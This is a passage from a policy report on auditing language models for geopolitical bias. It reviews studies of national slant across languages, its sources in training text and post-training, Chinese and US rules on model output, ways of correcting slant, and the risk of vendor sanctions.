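| Qwen3.5-397B (China) | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (China) | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

Every model was less even-handed with the contested countries, and the confidence interval for the gap excluded zero in all seven cases. The controls matter because two long answers always differ somewhat. To measure that background difference, Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of some prompts and kept the countries the same. This produced an average disparity of 2.54 on the contested items, compared with 3.78 when the names changed. Without a control, an auditor would have mistaken about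 two-thirds of the 3.78 for national slant. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's disparity on the contested pairs is among the highest in the table, but it was nearly as inconsistent about fictional countries.

A test of neutrality should measure refusals separately, because a model that declines to analyse an attack by one state but analyses the same attack by its rival has favoured one of them, even if nothing it writes is biased. Qwen3.5-122B refused outright for only one of the two countries in 18.0% of contested pairs, and in 22.3% it dismissed the scenario as false or disputed a country's status for only one of them. Leaving out every pair containing such a dismissal lowers its disparity from 4.96 to 3.27. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest disparity, but it refused 21.1% of the time and usually refused both versions, so part of its good score comes from not answering.

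Some one-sided dismissals may come from knowledge rather than loyalty. A model that has read about the war in Ukraine may accept a scenario in which Russia bombs Ukrainians but object that the reverse is implausible. When the researchers told the models to assume the stated facts were accurate, the disparity fell by 1.08 for Qwen3.5-122B and by 0.58 for Qwen3.5-397B. Whatever the cause, the user still gets unequal help, as the researchers note, but adding such an instruction to the system prompt might fix part of the problem.

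The study is stronger evidence that the models treated countries unequally than of which countries they favoured. In most pairs where the judging model found a lean, it found one towards Israel over Iran, Ukraine over Russia and the United States over China. When the countries' names were hidden from the judge on a smaller set, the share of leans in Iran's favour rose from 13% to 36%. China's share against the United States rose from 21% to 46%, close to even. The overall disparity barely changed. A Chinese judging model, GLM-4.7, also ranked the seven models in almost the same order. An institution that runs this kind of test should hide the names from whoever scores the answers, human or machine.

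### Asking for each claim and its reverse

Language models tend to agree with the statements they are given, and this can look like a political opinion. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by pairing statements with their reversals, a method survey researchers use with people who say yes to everything. One statement is that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability in the Taiwan Strait than to undermine it, and its reversal is that the commitment would do more to undermine stability. Agreeing with both is inconsistent, so it suggests a tendency to agree rather than a political opinion.

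The model chooses from strongly agree (2), agree (1), disagree (−1) and strongly disagree (−2). The researchers then flip signs where necessary so that a positive number always favours the American side and a negative one the Chinese side. The average of the two signed answers is the net bias. Half the distance between them is the swing, which measures how far the answer depends on the way someone put the question. Three invented models show how this works:

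| | Reply to the claim | Reply to the reverse | Signed scores | Net bias | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable, no position | Agree (1) | Agree (1) | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Convinced | Agree (1) | Disagree (−1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Strongly agree (2) | Agree (1) | 2 and −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

An auditor who asked only the original question would have recorded the first two models as equally pro-American.

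Guey and colleagues tested 11 models (five Chinese, five American and one French) on seven topics in English and Mandarin. They worded each topic in two opposing directions and ran every combination 64 times, for a total of 19,712 prompts. Mistral Small agreed with statements more than any other model, averaging 1.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, but its net bias was only 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Qwen3.6 Plus had a net bias of −0.73 (p = 0.003), so its position remained pro-Chinese when the wording was reversed. All five Chinese models had a negative net bias, from −1.19 for DeepSeek to −0.35 for GLM, while the American models ranged from −0.28 to 0.52. After a correction for making 11 comparisons, only four models, all Chinese, had a net bias clearly different from zero.

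One of the study's main comparisons is less solid. Mistral and Qwen both had an overall swing of 0.22, and the researchers infer that the two models are equally agreeable. But on any single topic, the swing is the same size as the model's average agreement with the two versions, as the table of invented models shows, and Mistral's average agreement was 1.22. Its overall swing can be as low as 0.22 only because agreeing favours the American side on some topics and the Chinese side on others, so the swings cancel in the total. Net bias can cancel across topics in the same way. Guey's team also found that the gap between American and Chinese models was 1.50 points on Taiwan but only 0.14 on the role of the dollar. An institution should therefore calculate both the swing and the net bias for each topic it works on and be wary of a single overall number.

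Refusals are a problem here too, because the study scores a refusal to take sides as 0, the same as a balanced answer. ByteDance's Seed model took no side in 57.7% of its replies. Its score on the rest is −1.70, further from zero than the overall score of any of the 11 models. The test also makes models choose between fixed options, whereas officials ask open questions and get paragraphs back, so a model could pass and still describe one government's claims more favorably than another's. The answers also changed with the language of the question, so an institution has to test in every language it uses.

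### What a neutral answer would be

Testing whether a model is neutral requires some agreement about what a neutral answer looks like, and there is little. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that complete neutrality is impossible because a moderate position is still a position and silence tends to help the stronger party. They conclude that developers should aim for approximations and be open about the drawbacks. Refusing to answer, for example, is safe but unhelpful, while presenting every reasonable view is fair but makes answers long and can make weak claims look respectable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all hold at once. For example, a summary that gives two governments equal space is neutral in procedure, but not in effect if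 one has a much weaker case, because the equal space helps that government.

Other researchers have tried to define a neutral answer by how people receive it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it equally and no other answer would get higher equal approval. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 contested issues such as abortion and gun control. Answers with a short paragraph for each side met the standard most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and people's approval of them was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took only their own side.

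This definition suits institutions that depend on both sides' trust, and mediators already do something similar when they show a draft to each party before circulating it. The definition has two weaknesses here. Volunteers in an online survey have no reason to hide their reactions, while a government may reject a fair text to get a more favorable one. The researchers also deliberately chose issues that depend on values and left out purely factual disputes, but many disputes between states are about facts, such as who fired first.

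The serious objection to equal treatment is what journalists call false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. If satellite images show that one army shelled a hospital, a summary in which "both sides trade accusations" is inaccurate and favours that army. Two recent attempts to define neutrality for AI take this into account. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used models to grade encyclopaedia articles, requires articles to present significant viewpoints in proportion and not to exaggerate fringe ones. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets a different standard for each type of question and counts false equivalence between strong and weak evidence as a failure.

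The objection applies to some tests more than others. It is weak against name-swapping, because swapping the names also swaps who did what. If the original scenario has one army shelling a hospital, the swapped version has the other army shelling it, and a neutral model condemns the shelling in both, since impartiality requires judging the same conduct by the same standard. The objection is stronger where a name carries relevant information. Whether the ICC has jurisdiction can depend on which of the two states has joined the Rome Statute, so a legal answer may properly change when the names do.

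The objection means that zero is the right target only for open questions in the test that reverses each claim. Guey and colleagues also tried items on settled science, including whether human activity or natural variation has done more to cause recent warming. The models with firm positions scored a net 2 with no swing, which is the most one-sided result possible and the correct one. A question about how an American commitment would affect stability in the Taiwan Strait calls for a forecast, so zero seems a fair target. Xinjiang is different because the UN's human rights office found in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs there may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects the finding, but a UN body could hardly require its model to treat the matter as evenly balanced.

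One test of neutrality is whether a model's picture of each state matches that state's actual behaviour. Choi and colleagues prefer this standard for international relations to one that requires a model to treat all countries alike, but their results show how much judgment goes into measuring actual behaviour. They ranked the five permanent members of the Security Council by their votes on its failed drafts. A vote against lowered a state's score by twice as much as a vote in favour raised it. China came first on six of seven topics, including human rights. All four models placed China lower than this ranking did on at least six topics, and Choi and colleagues count this as a bias against China. Many human rights lawyers would reject the ranking and agree with the models.

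Another of their tests seems to contradict their definition. They told models, falsely, that a resolution had failed because one permanent member vetoed it, and asked which member it was. Mistral's model named Russia for 584 of roughly 650 resolutions. The study treats this as bias because nobody had vetoed any of the resolutions. But Russia, counting the Soviet Union's vetoes, has cast more than any other member, so someone who knew the record and had to guess would also name Russia most often.

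Unlike researchers, institutions can test a model against their own findings. Where a court has ruled or an authorised body has established a fact, the model should be judged on whether its answers match that finding, even if the finding goes against one party. Where the institution has made no finding, the model should attribute claims to whoever made them and treat both sides the same way. The ICRC stays out of such controversies altogether, so it might reasonably want its model to decline to answer, provided it does so for both parties.

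### Names for disputed places

One part of neutrality, the choice of place names, needs no theory because institutions have already settled it. The United Nations' *Nomenclature of the Falkland Islands (Malvinas)* (1999) tells staff to write "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)" in English and "Islas Malvinas (Falkland Islands)" in Spanish, following a 1965 decision by a General Assembly committee. A model that translated the English name word for word would put the British name first in a Spanish document. Country names come from UNTERM, the UN's terminology database, according to *Country names and currencies*, a page of the UN's editorial manual. The manual also lists a directive on the terms "Persian Gulf" and "Gulf".

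Testing this takes little work. Staff can search old documents for sentences that mention disputed places and have the model translate or redraft them in each official language. A short script can then count the names that don't match the list, so no second model has to judge the answers.

A perfect score shows that the model follows the institution's rules, not that everyone will consider it neutral. UN-Habitat's *main instances of disputed territories* (2022), a list from the UN's agency for towns and cities, includes Jammu and Kashmir, Kosovo and "Taiwan, Province of China", a name the government in Taipei rejects. Still, an official who uses an agreed name can defend it by citing the organisation's decision, which isn't possible for a name that came only from the model. Agreed names also complicate name-swapping, because exchanging "China" and "Taiwan, Province of China" changes a sentence's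 meaning. In Abboud and colleagues' study, 56 of the 260 one-sided dismissals were about a country's status, but every model still showed a gap when the three pairs with contested statehood were left out.

### Matching the test to the task

The test should match the work the model will do. For example, a test of a model's opinions about Taiwan is weak evidence of how well it translates a procurement manual.

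| Task | Test | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Translating documents | Check against the agreed names | Every name matches the list, in every language |
| Summarising two governments' statements | Swap the names | The same wording whichever government made the statement |
| Sifting evidence of war crimes | Swap the names, then compare error rates for each party | The same ranking for the same act, and equally few misses for both |
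| Answering staff questions about a dispute | Ask each claim and its reverse | The same position both times: near zero on open questions, and the institution's finding on settled ones |
| Forecasting votes | Compare with the named state's real votes, including on failed drafts | Clearly better than answering "yes" every time |

The border summary from the previous section shows what a name-swapping test involves. Staff take pairs of statements from disputes that have ended and replace the real towns and dates with invented ones. They then make a second version that swaps which government made which statement. The model summarises both versions. Someone who can't see the names compares the summaries, checking whether a government "stated" or "claimed" something, whose points come first and what is left out. A third run, with the governments' names unswapped and the instruction slightly reworded,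 measures how much the summaries vary anyway. Only differences beyond that variation count against the model.

Institutions should test the model with the same system prompt, documents and settings they use daily, since any of these can change the answers. Chupilkin recommends that anyone reporting a geopolitical audit publish how often the model gave each reply alongside the final score. These frequencies are a useful early check for an institution, because a model that supports 97% of what it reads is a poor choice for assessing proposals, whichever government's positions its answers appear to match.

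Results can also conflict, and averaging them would hide the conflict. A model might respond consistently when staff reverse a claim about a border, but still write "claimed" for one government and "stated" for the other. Such a model could answer officials' questions, but it should not draft summaries.

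## Finding where a model's national slant comes from

If an audit shows that a model treats one government's claims more favorably than another's, the right response depends on the cause. If the slant comes from the text the model learned from, other models trained on similar text probably share it, so changing vendors may not help much. If the developer introduced it in post-training, another developer's model may not have it. Staff can sometimes work around a slant that appears only in some languages. A slant that the law requires is the hardest to negotiate away, because the developer can't legally remove it at home.

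Researchers have studied these causes mostly through China, whose state media are unusually easy to trace. There is less evidence on other countries, including the United States.

### Training text

A government that controls the press publishes a great deal of free, repetitive text, and AI companies collect web text in bulk. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes six linked studies of whether such text changes what models write.

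| Study | What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compared about 189 million Chinese web documents from CulturaX, an open training dataset, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected | 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of those articles | The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases from memory |
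| 3 | Continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, an American open-weight model, on scripted articles | After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time |
| 4 | Asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then had nine people compare the unlabelled answers | They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, against about 50% for questions that weren't about China |
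| 5 | Repeated the comparison with 952 questions that real users had asked | All the commercial models were more favourable when asked in Chinese |
| 6 | Asked 4,941 questions about 37 countries, each in English and in a language spoken mainly in that country | The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government |

State wording was much more common in political text. Depending on the keyword, it appeared in 3.28% to 23.98% of the documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the rest came from other sites that had copied the wording. A developer who blocked every official Chinese site would therefore leave most of the state's wording in place.

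The Llama experiment is the only one of the six that changes the training text. Waight and colleagues also trained copies on state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, and on random Chinese web pages. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on random pages answered that it was, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country. The difference remained even though each copy went through ordinary English post-training before the test.

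However, Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese text, and the researchers trained it on a concentrated set of the articles after its original training. A commercial model is trained on such articles mixed in with all the other text its developer has gathered. The experiment shows that state media can produce a slant, but not how much of the slant in ChatGPT or Claude comes from state media.

Chinese speakers may also write more warmly about China without any state influence. The 37-country study partly addresses this objection, because in countries with a free press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, and sometimes less so. This is still a correlation, and countries with tight control of the press differ from the others in many ways.

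Larger models did no better. An AI judge rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, the figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. These models are now old, but the researchers got similar results when they repeated three of the studies with the newest models available at publication. A vendor's nationality therefore offers little protection against this slant, since OpenAI and Anthropic are American and their models still favoured the Chinese government more when people wrote to them in Chinese.

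### Post-training

Some developers of open-weight models publish both a base model, which has only gone through pre-training, and a chat model, which has also gone through post-training. Comparing the two shows roughly what post-training changed. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares seven such pairs, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones.

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second's airspace and the second shoots it down, killing the crew. They asked each model which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A consistent model should name a different country each time, and they based their main results on the 31 scenarios where most models did. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries, swapped the order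 to cancel any preference for whichever came first, and ran everything in English, French and Chinese.

They measured preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model picks China to the probability that it picks the other country. Zero means even odds, +1 means about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and −1 means the same odds against China. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.15). The chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

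Post-training moved six of the seven models towards the developer's side. All three Western models became less favourable to China, by 0.72 to 2.04 log-odds. Three of the four Chinese models became more favourable, while 01.AI's Yi became slightly less so.

"The developer's side" refers to attitudes to China, though, not to the developer's own country. The French model, Mistral, disfavoured France when Bladon and Bent asked in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when they asked in French (+0.45).

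The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests:

- If each model had moved at random, a split of six to one or more extreme would come up about one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also takes account of the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but Qwen alone contributes more than a third of the total shift.
- Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The other three Chinese chat models finished between −0.72 and +0.17.
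- The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a frontier system.
- A base model may hold preferences that a multiple-choice question can't bring out. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the permitted answers, so its score says almost nothing. The other six put at least 99% there.
- The scenarios left out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and similar subjects, where Chinese developers' preferences are probably strongest.

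Qwen's slant also depended on the answer format. When it had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. Officials usually ask for explanations, so the 18-to-1 figure probably overstates the slant they would see.

Other tests also suggest that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's national slant. In Choi and colleagues' test, four models overestimated Western support for Security Council drafts, and one of them was Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. In Chupilkin's General Assembly study, DeepSeek, also a Chinese model, was closer to France than to any other permanent member of the Security Council.

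### How far both can be right

Waight's team concludes that slant comes from the data, and Bladon and Bent conclude that it doesn't. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Waight's team mostly compared a model's answers in two languages to questions about a country's own leaders and institutions. Bladon and Bent's main result compares two versions of a model, in English only, on invented incidents between countries. A base model could be neutral about a border clash in English and still repeat official language about the Communist Party in Chinese.

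Bladon and Bent's own figures also give the training-text explanation some support. All seven base models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81 log-odds. If language made no difference, the chance of all seven shifting in the same direction would be about 1 in 64. However, the shifts are small, and an AI model translated the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. This translation may have tilted the scenarios.

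Waight's team never claims that post-training is harmless, and the six studies do not rule out a large effect from it. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training might only reveal a preference the base model already had. They also cannot tell whether a developer intended the change, since tuning a model to be polite or cautious could shift its view of countries as a side effect.

A study of much more trivial preferences suggests that deep preferences might come mostly from pre-training and shallow ones mostly from post-training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and looked for answers that came up at least 20 times in 30. They then put the same question in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a preference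 deep if it persisted across these situations and shallow if it didn't. For Olmo, an open model whose developer publishes every stage of training, 9.8% of questions showed a deep preference straight after pre-training and 12.6% at the end of post-training. The share showing a shallow preference rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

Nobody has tested whether national slant behaves the same way. If it does, pre-training would set a few stable preferences and post-training would add many that depend on how a question is worded. That would fit Qwen's large score on a multiple-choice question and its much smaller score after it gave an explanation.

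Training text probably causes much of the difference between languages. Post-training can probably also push a model strongly towards one country, as it seems to have done with Qwen. Neither paper supports choosing a model by its developer's nationality.

### The language of the question

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, directly compared the influence of language and origin. They put 60 political issues from news coverage, 30 about the United States and 30 about China, into writing requests such as a letter, a report outline or the plot of a novel. This made 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese for each of four models. Another model, which they had checked against 500 human-labelled answers, then sorted every text by its stance on the issue, from entirely positive to entirely negative. The table combines the mostly negative and entirely negative texts.

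| Model | Negative on Chinese issues, in English | In Chinese | Negative on US issues, in English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 33.4% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 39.7% | 32.6% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 34.1% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 27.1% | 10.8% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

In English, DeepSeek criticised China about as often as GPT-4o-mini did. In Chinese, all four models criticised China less. The two Chinese models also criticised the United States more in Chinese, but the American models did not. An official who tested DeepSeek only in English would have missed most of this.

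Overall, changing the language altered the mix of stances more than changing the model's country of origin. The average difference was 0.0663 for language and 0.0559 for origin, on a scale where zero means an identical mix. That gap is statistically significant but not large, and origin mattered more on many American issues. The language effect was strongest on Chinese politics, which is also where Waight's team found the most state wording in the training text. Lim and Röttger call their results on origin descriptive, since two models from different countries differ in many other ways.

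*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), a study of the war in Ukraine, extends the question to 112 languages and much newer models. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements. Each model rated each statement ten times in every language, giving 67,200 scores. The balance is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so it runs from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian).

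The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts: −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages. Countries with higher, more Russia-leaning scores tended to have a better public opinion of Russia (correlation 0.57 across 35 countries), to support Ukraine less in UN votes (0.38 across 183) and to give it less aid (−0.71 across 41 donors).

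Some of the pro-Ukrainian statements, such as the one on Ukraine's recognised borders, agree with positions that the General Assembly has adopted, so the lean towards Ukraine isn't itself a fault for the UN. The 25-point gap between the Ukrainian and Russian versions of the same questions is the worrying part.

Some of the remaining variation may come from language problems rather than political slant. The least pro-Ukrainian score, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. A model that only partly understands a statement may give it a middle rating, which pulls the balance towards zero and makes the model look more pro-Russian. Machines also produced and checked the translations, so errors in the less common languages could have the same effect. Neither explanation works well for Russian or Mandarin.

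These language effects may all arise because the model infers the user's nationality and adjusts its answers to suit. Abboud and colleagues ran a closely related test in which users stated their nationality. Answers moved towards the user's country in 12% to 33% of pairs and away from it in 7% to 23%, and the net shift was significant for only one of the seven models. Language probably affects answers more through what it calls up from training than through what it reveals about the user.

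The language of the question affects some models more than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to models in four languages. GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same answers in all four, while Mistral's and Llama's answers varied a great deal. The differences between the German and French answers also didn't match the real voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland, so the neat correspondence that Chupilkin found may not hold for domestic politics.

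Changing the prompt language can also shift different models' advice in opposite directions. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) found that Llama-4 gave more coercive strategic advice in Turkish than in English, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more cooperative advice. Staff therefore can't apply one rule to every model, such as expecting harsher advice outside English.

### Working in six official languages

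The UN's official languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Delegates and staff have a right to expect the same service in each, and a model that describes a dispute differently in Russian and in French doesn't provide it. Two desk officers could ask the same approved tool the same question in different languages, get answers that lean different ways, and each believe theirs was the UN's neutral summary.

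Waight's team expects state media to have the most influence where a language belongs mainly to one country and the developer has relatively little other text in it. Of the six languages, Chinese comes closest to belonging to one country. The team didn't include Russian among its 37 languages, but Chupilkin's results give reason to test it carefully. The other four are official languages in many countries with different governments, which probably dilutes the influence of any one government. But this doesn't make them neutral, as Mistral's shift on France shows.

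Doing everything in English and translating the result would give everyone the same text, but it would also make the English lean the standard one. In Lim and Röttger's study, every model was most critical of China in English. Waight and colleagues similarly point out that a developer could hide the gap between languages by translating every question internally, but the training text would still influence the answers.

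Asking in English doesn't avoid the effect if the documents are in another language. Bladon and Bent tried all four combinations of English and Chinese for the scenario and the question. With Mistral, an English scenario and question gave −3.02 on the China scale. Changing only the question to Chinese gave −1.09, and changing only the scenario gave −0.03. Mistral's scores are the least reliable in the study, but the result suggests that the language of the documents matters more than the language of the question.

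*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested how models respond when texts in different languages contradict each other. Models from both Western and Eastern developers tended to discount the Russian text and favour the Chinese one. An official who gives a model conflicting Russian and Turkish statements and asks what happened may therefore get the Turkish version simply because of the language.

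Testing a model in several languages takes more work. Six languages give 15 pairs of answers to compare for each question. If the source documents can also be in any of the six, there are 36 combinations of document language and question language. Few institutions can check them all for every task, so it makes sense to start with the combinations staff use and the languages of the parties to the dispute.

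Whoever compares the answers should see them all in one language and without labels, as the judges in Waight's fourth study did. Otherwise they may be reacting to the language. If the answers disagree, the wording is probably contested, and a person should write the text from the documents.

The UN Secretariat's chatbot for official documents would be a good place to begin testing, since it already answers in all six UN languages. Its answers may vary less between languages than an ordinary chatbot's because it works from the Secretariat's own documents, but only a test can show whether they do.

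### What governments require of model output

Chinese law directly regulates AI-generated content. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and list categories of prohibited content. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including foreign services that people there can reach. Organisations that use AI only internally are exempt.

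Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also register with the local internet regulator. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 48 new services completed the process in January and February 2026.

Other rules apply earlier, to how companies build their models. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* describes a 2025 national standard that covers the security of training data and of the model itself. In its translation, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, the American research centre CSET comments that it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

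In December 2025, China proposed rules for human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, that would have required developers to use training data in line with "socialist core values" (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*). It introduced rules on this kind of AI in July 2026 (Zhao, *China's new AI rules*).

China's rules for AI models don't bind a UN office in Geneva. But a developer is unlikely to train one model for the Chinese public and another for everybody else, so the export version probably carries much of what the law requires at home. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, distinguishes restrictions that companies build in during training from filters on their online services. Downloading the model removes the filters but not the restrictions built in during training. The paper also notes that the censorship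 in DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and carries over to models that other developers trained on its output. An institution could therefore get the same censorship from a model that isn't sold under a Chinese name, so it should ask vendors which models' output they trained on.

American rules work through what the government buys. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set out two principles, and the White House budget office's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directed federal agencies to write them into their contracts for language models.

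The first principle, truth-seeking, calls for accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

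Agencies have since begun to apply the memo. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause that allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems". After industry complained, the June version instead called for them to "maximize" their use of models from US-incorporated companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June version kept the duty to follow the two principles, no longer cited diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, and exempted models inside common products such as word processors. The final clause made further changes that industry had requested and took effect on 19 October (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026).

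China's rules prescribe values for every public chatbot, while US rules forbid built-in partisanship in the products the government buys. A neutral institution could adopt most of the American wording, but the US government decides what counts as dogma, and a vendor with large federal contracts has a reason to tune its models to that judgment for all its customers. Neither US principle mentions foreign governments, and nobody appears to have measured whether the principles have changed how American models describe disputes between states.

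Under the memo, an agency may ask a vendor to disclose any changes it made to comply with the rules of a non-US government, and any training done outside the United States. An institution could usefully ask every vendor the same question, without exempting the United States.

### Tracing and correcting a slant

An institution can't inspect a commercial model's training data, but it can narrow down the cause with a few comparisons.

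| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in several languages | Training text, especially if each language favours its own government | Comparing the versions, and having a person write contested passages |
| The base and chat versions of an open-weight model | Post-training, if only the chat version leans | Another developer's model, or further tuning |
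| The developer's online service and the downloaded model | A filter or system prompt, if only the service refuses | Using the downloaded copy |
| The model with and without the institution's own system prompt | The institution's instructions | Rewriting them |

Simply telling a model to be fair seems to do very little to correct its national slant. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models two national accounts of each of 109 historical events involving Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States. They asked which account was correct, and the models could also answer "both" or "neither". On events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81.0% of the time, and 83.3% when the prompt also asked for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes. The rates for the other three models changed by about five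 points, in different directions.

These percentages come from 14 events with three runs each, or 42 answers, so GPT-4o-mini's change amounts to a single answer. The study could easily have missed a modest effect, but it did detect a large one. When the researchers told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese account at least 92% of the time. An instruction to be unbiased is less specific, because it leaves the model to work out which parts of its answer are biased.

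More specific instructions work better. Bladon and Bent told Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. When they asked who had acted more justifiably, its preference for China fell from +3.09 to +1.37 in log-odds, or from about 22:1 to about 4:1. On the opposite question, the preference fell by only 36%.

Labeling each account with the side it came from also had large but inconsistent effects in Salnikov and colleagues' study. The Russian model GigaChat went from rating the two accounts equally correct 14.3% of the time to 61.9%, while Meta's Llama 4 went from 42.9% to 21.4%. Because the same sentence can improve one model's answers and worsen another's, an institution should write its neutrality instruction for the particular task and run the audit with and without it.

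Another approach, called steering, changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers search the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it writes, for a pattern that goes with a behaviour such as refusing to answer. They then add or subtract that pattern while the model runs. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that this largely removed refusals on politically sensitive topics from open-weight Chinese models. However, a model that stops refusing to discuss Taiwan may still give a one-sided answer.

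*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used steering to reduce political leaning in two small models, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek, across several languages. It measured left-right and libertarian-authoritarian leanings, not preferences between countries. The method also aligns every other language with English before it corrects the leaning. This would be a questionable form of neutrality for a body with six official languages, because it could make the Russian and Chinese answers more consistent by making them more like the English ones.

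Further training is the remaining option, and the evidence on it is also indirect. Vo and colleagues trained their models further to give more varied answers, which cut deep preferences by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. They conclude that deep preferences are harder to remove. But shallow preferences were more common to begin with, at 25.0% against 10.8% in the Olmo model they examined most closely. If the extra training started from similar levels, it removed about two-fifths of each. Rewriting the prompt removed only about 15% of the deep preferences and 23% of the shallow ones.

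Steering and further training both require access to the model's parameters, so they are mainly options for an open-weight model that the institution runs on its own machines. After any correction, the institution should repeat the audit in every language its staff use, because a fix that works in English may do nothing in Russian.

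## Planning for a vendor that is ordered to stop

An institution can lose access to a model that passes every audit, because the vendor's government can order the vendor to stop supplying it. No government appears to have cut an international body off from an AI model yet. The closest case is the International Criminal Court, which ran largely on American software. Since February 2025 the United States has imposed sanctions on the court's officials and then on the court itself. The same laws would bind an American AI company, so the court's experience is a fair guide to what could happen with an AI model.

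### How the court came to depend on American companies

Herman von Hebel became registrar, or chief administrator, of the International Criminal Court in 2013. He told Lingsma for *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026) that the nationality of suppliers was not yet a topic. The court wanted to stop working on paper, and its member states were not letting its budget grow. One of Lingsma's sources remembers a 2018 overview of the court's five main software products, three of them from Microsoft.

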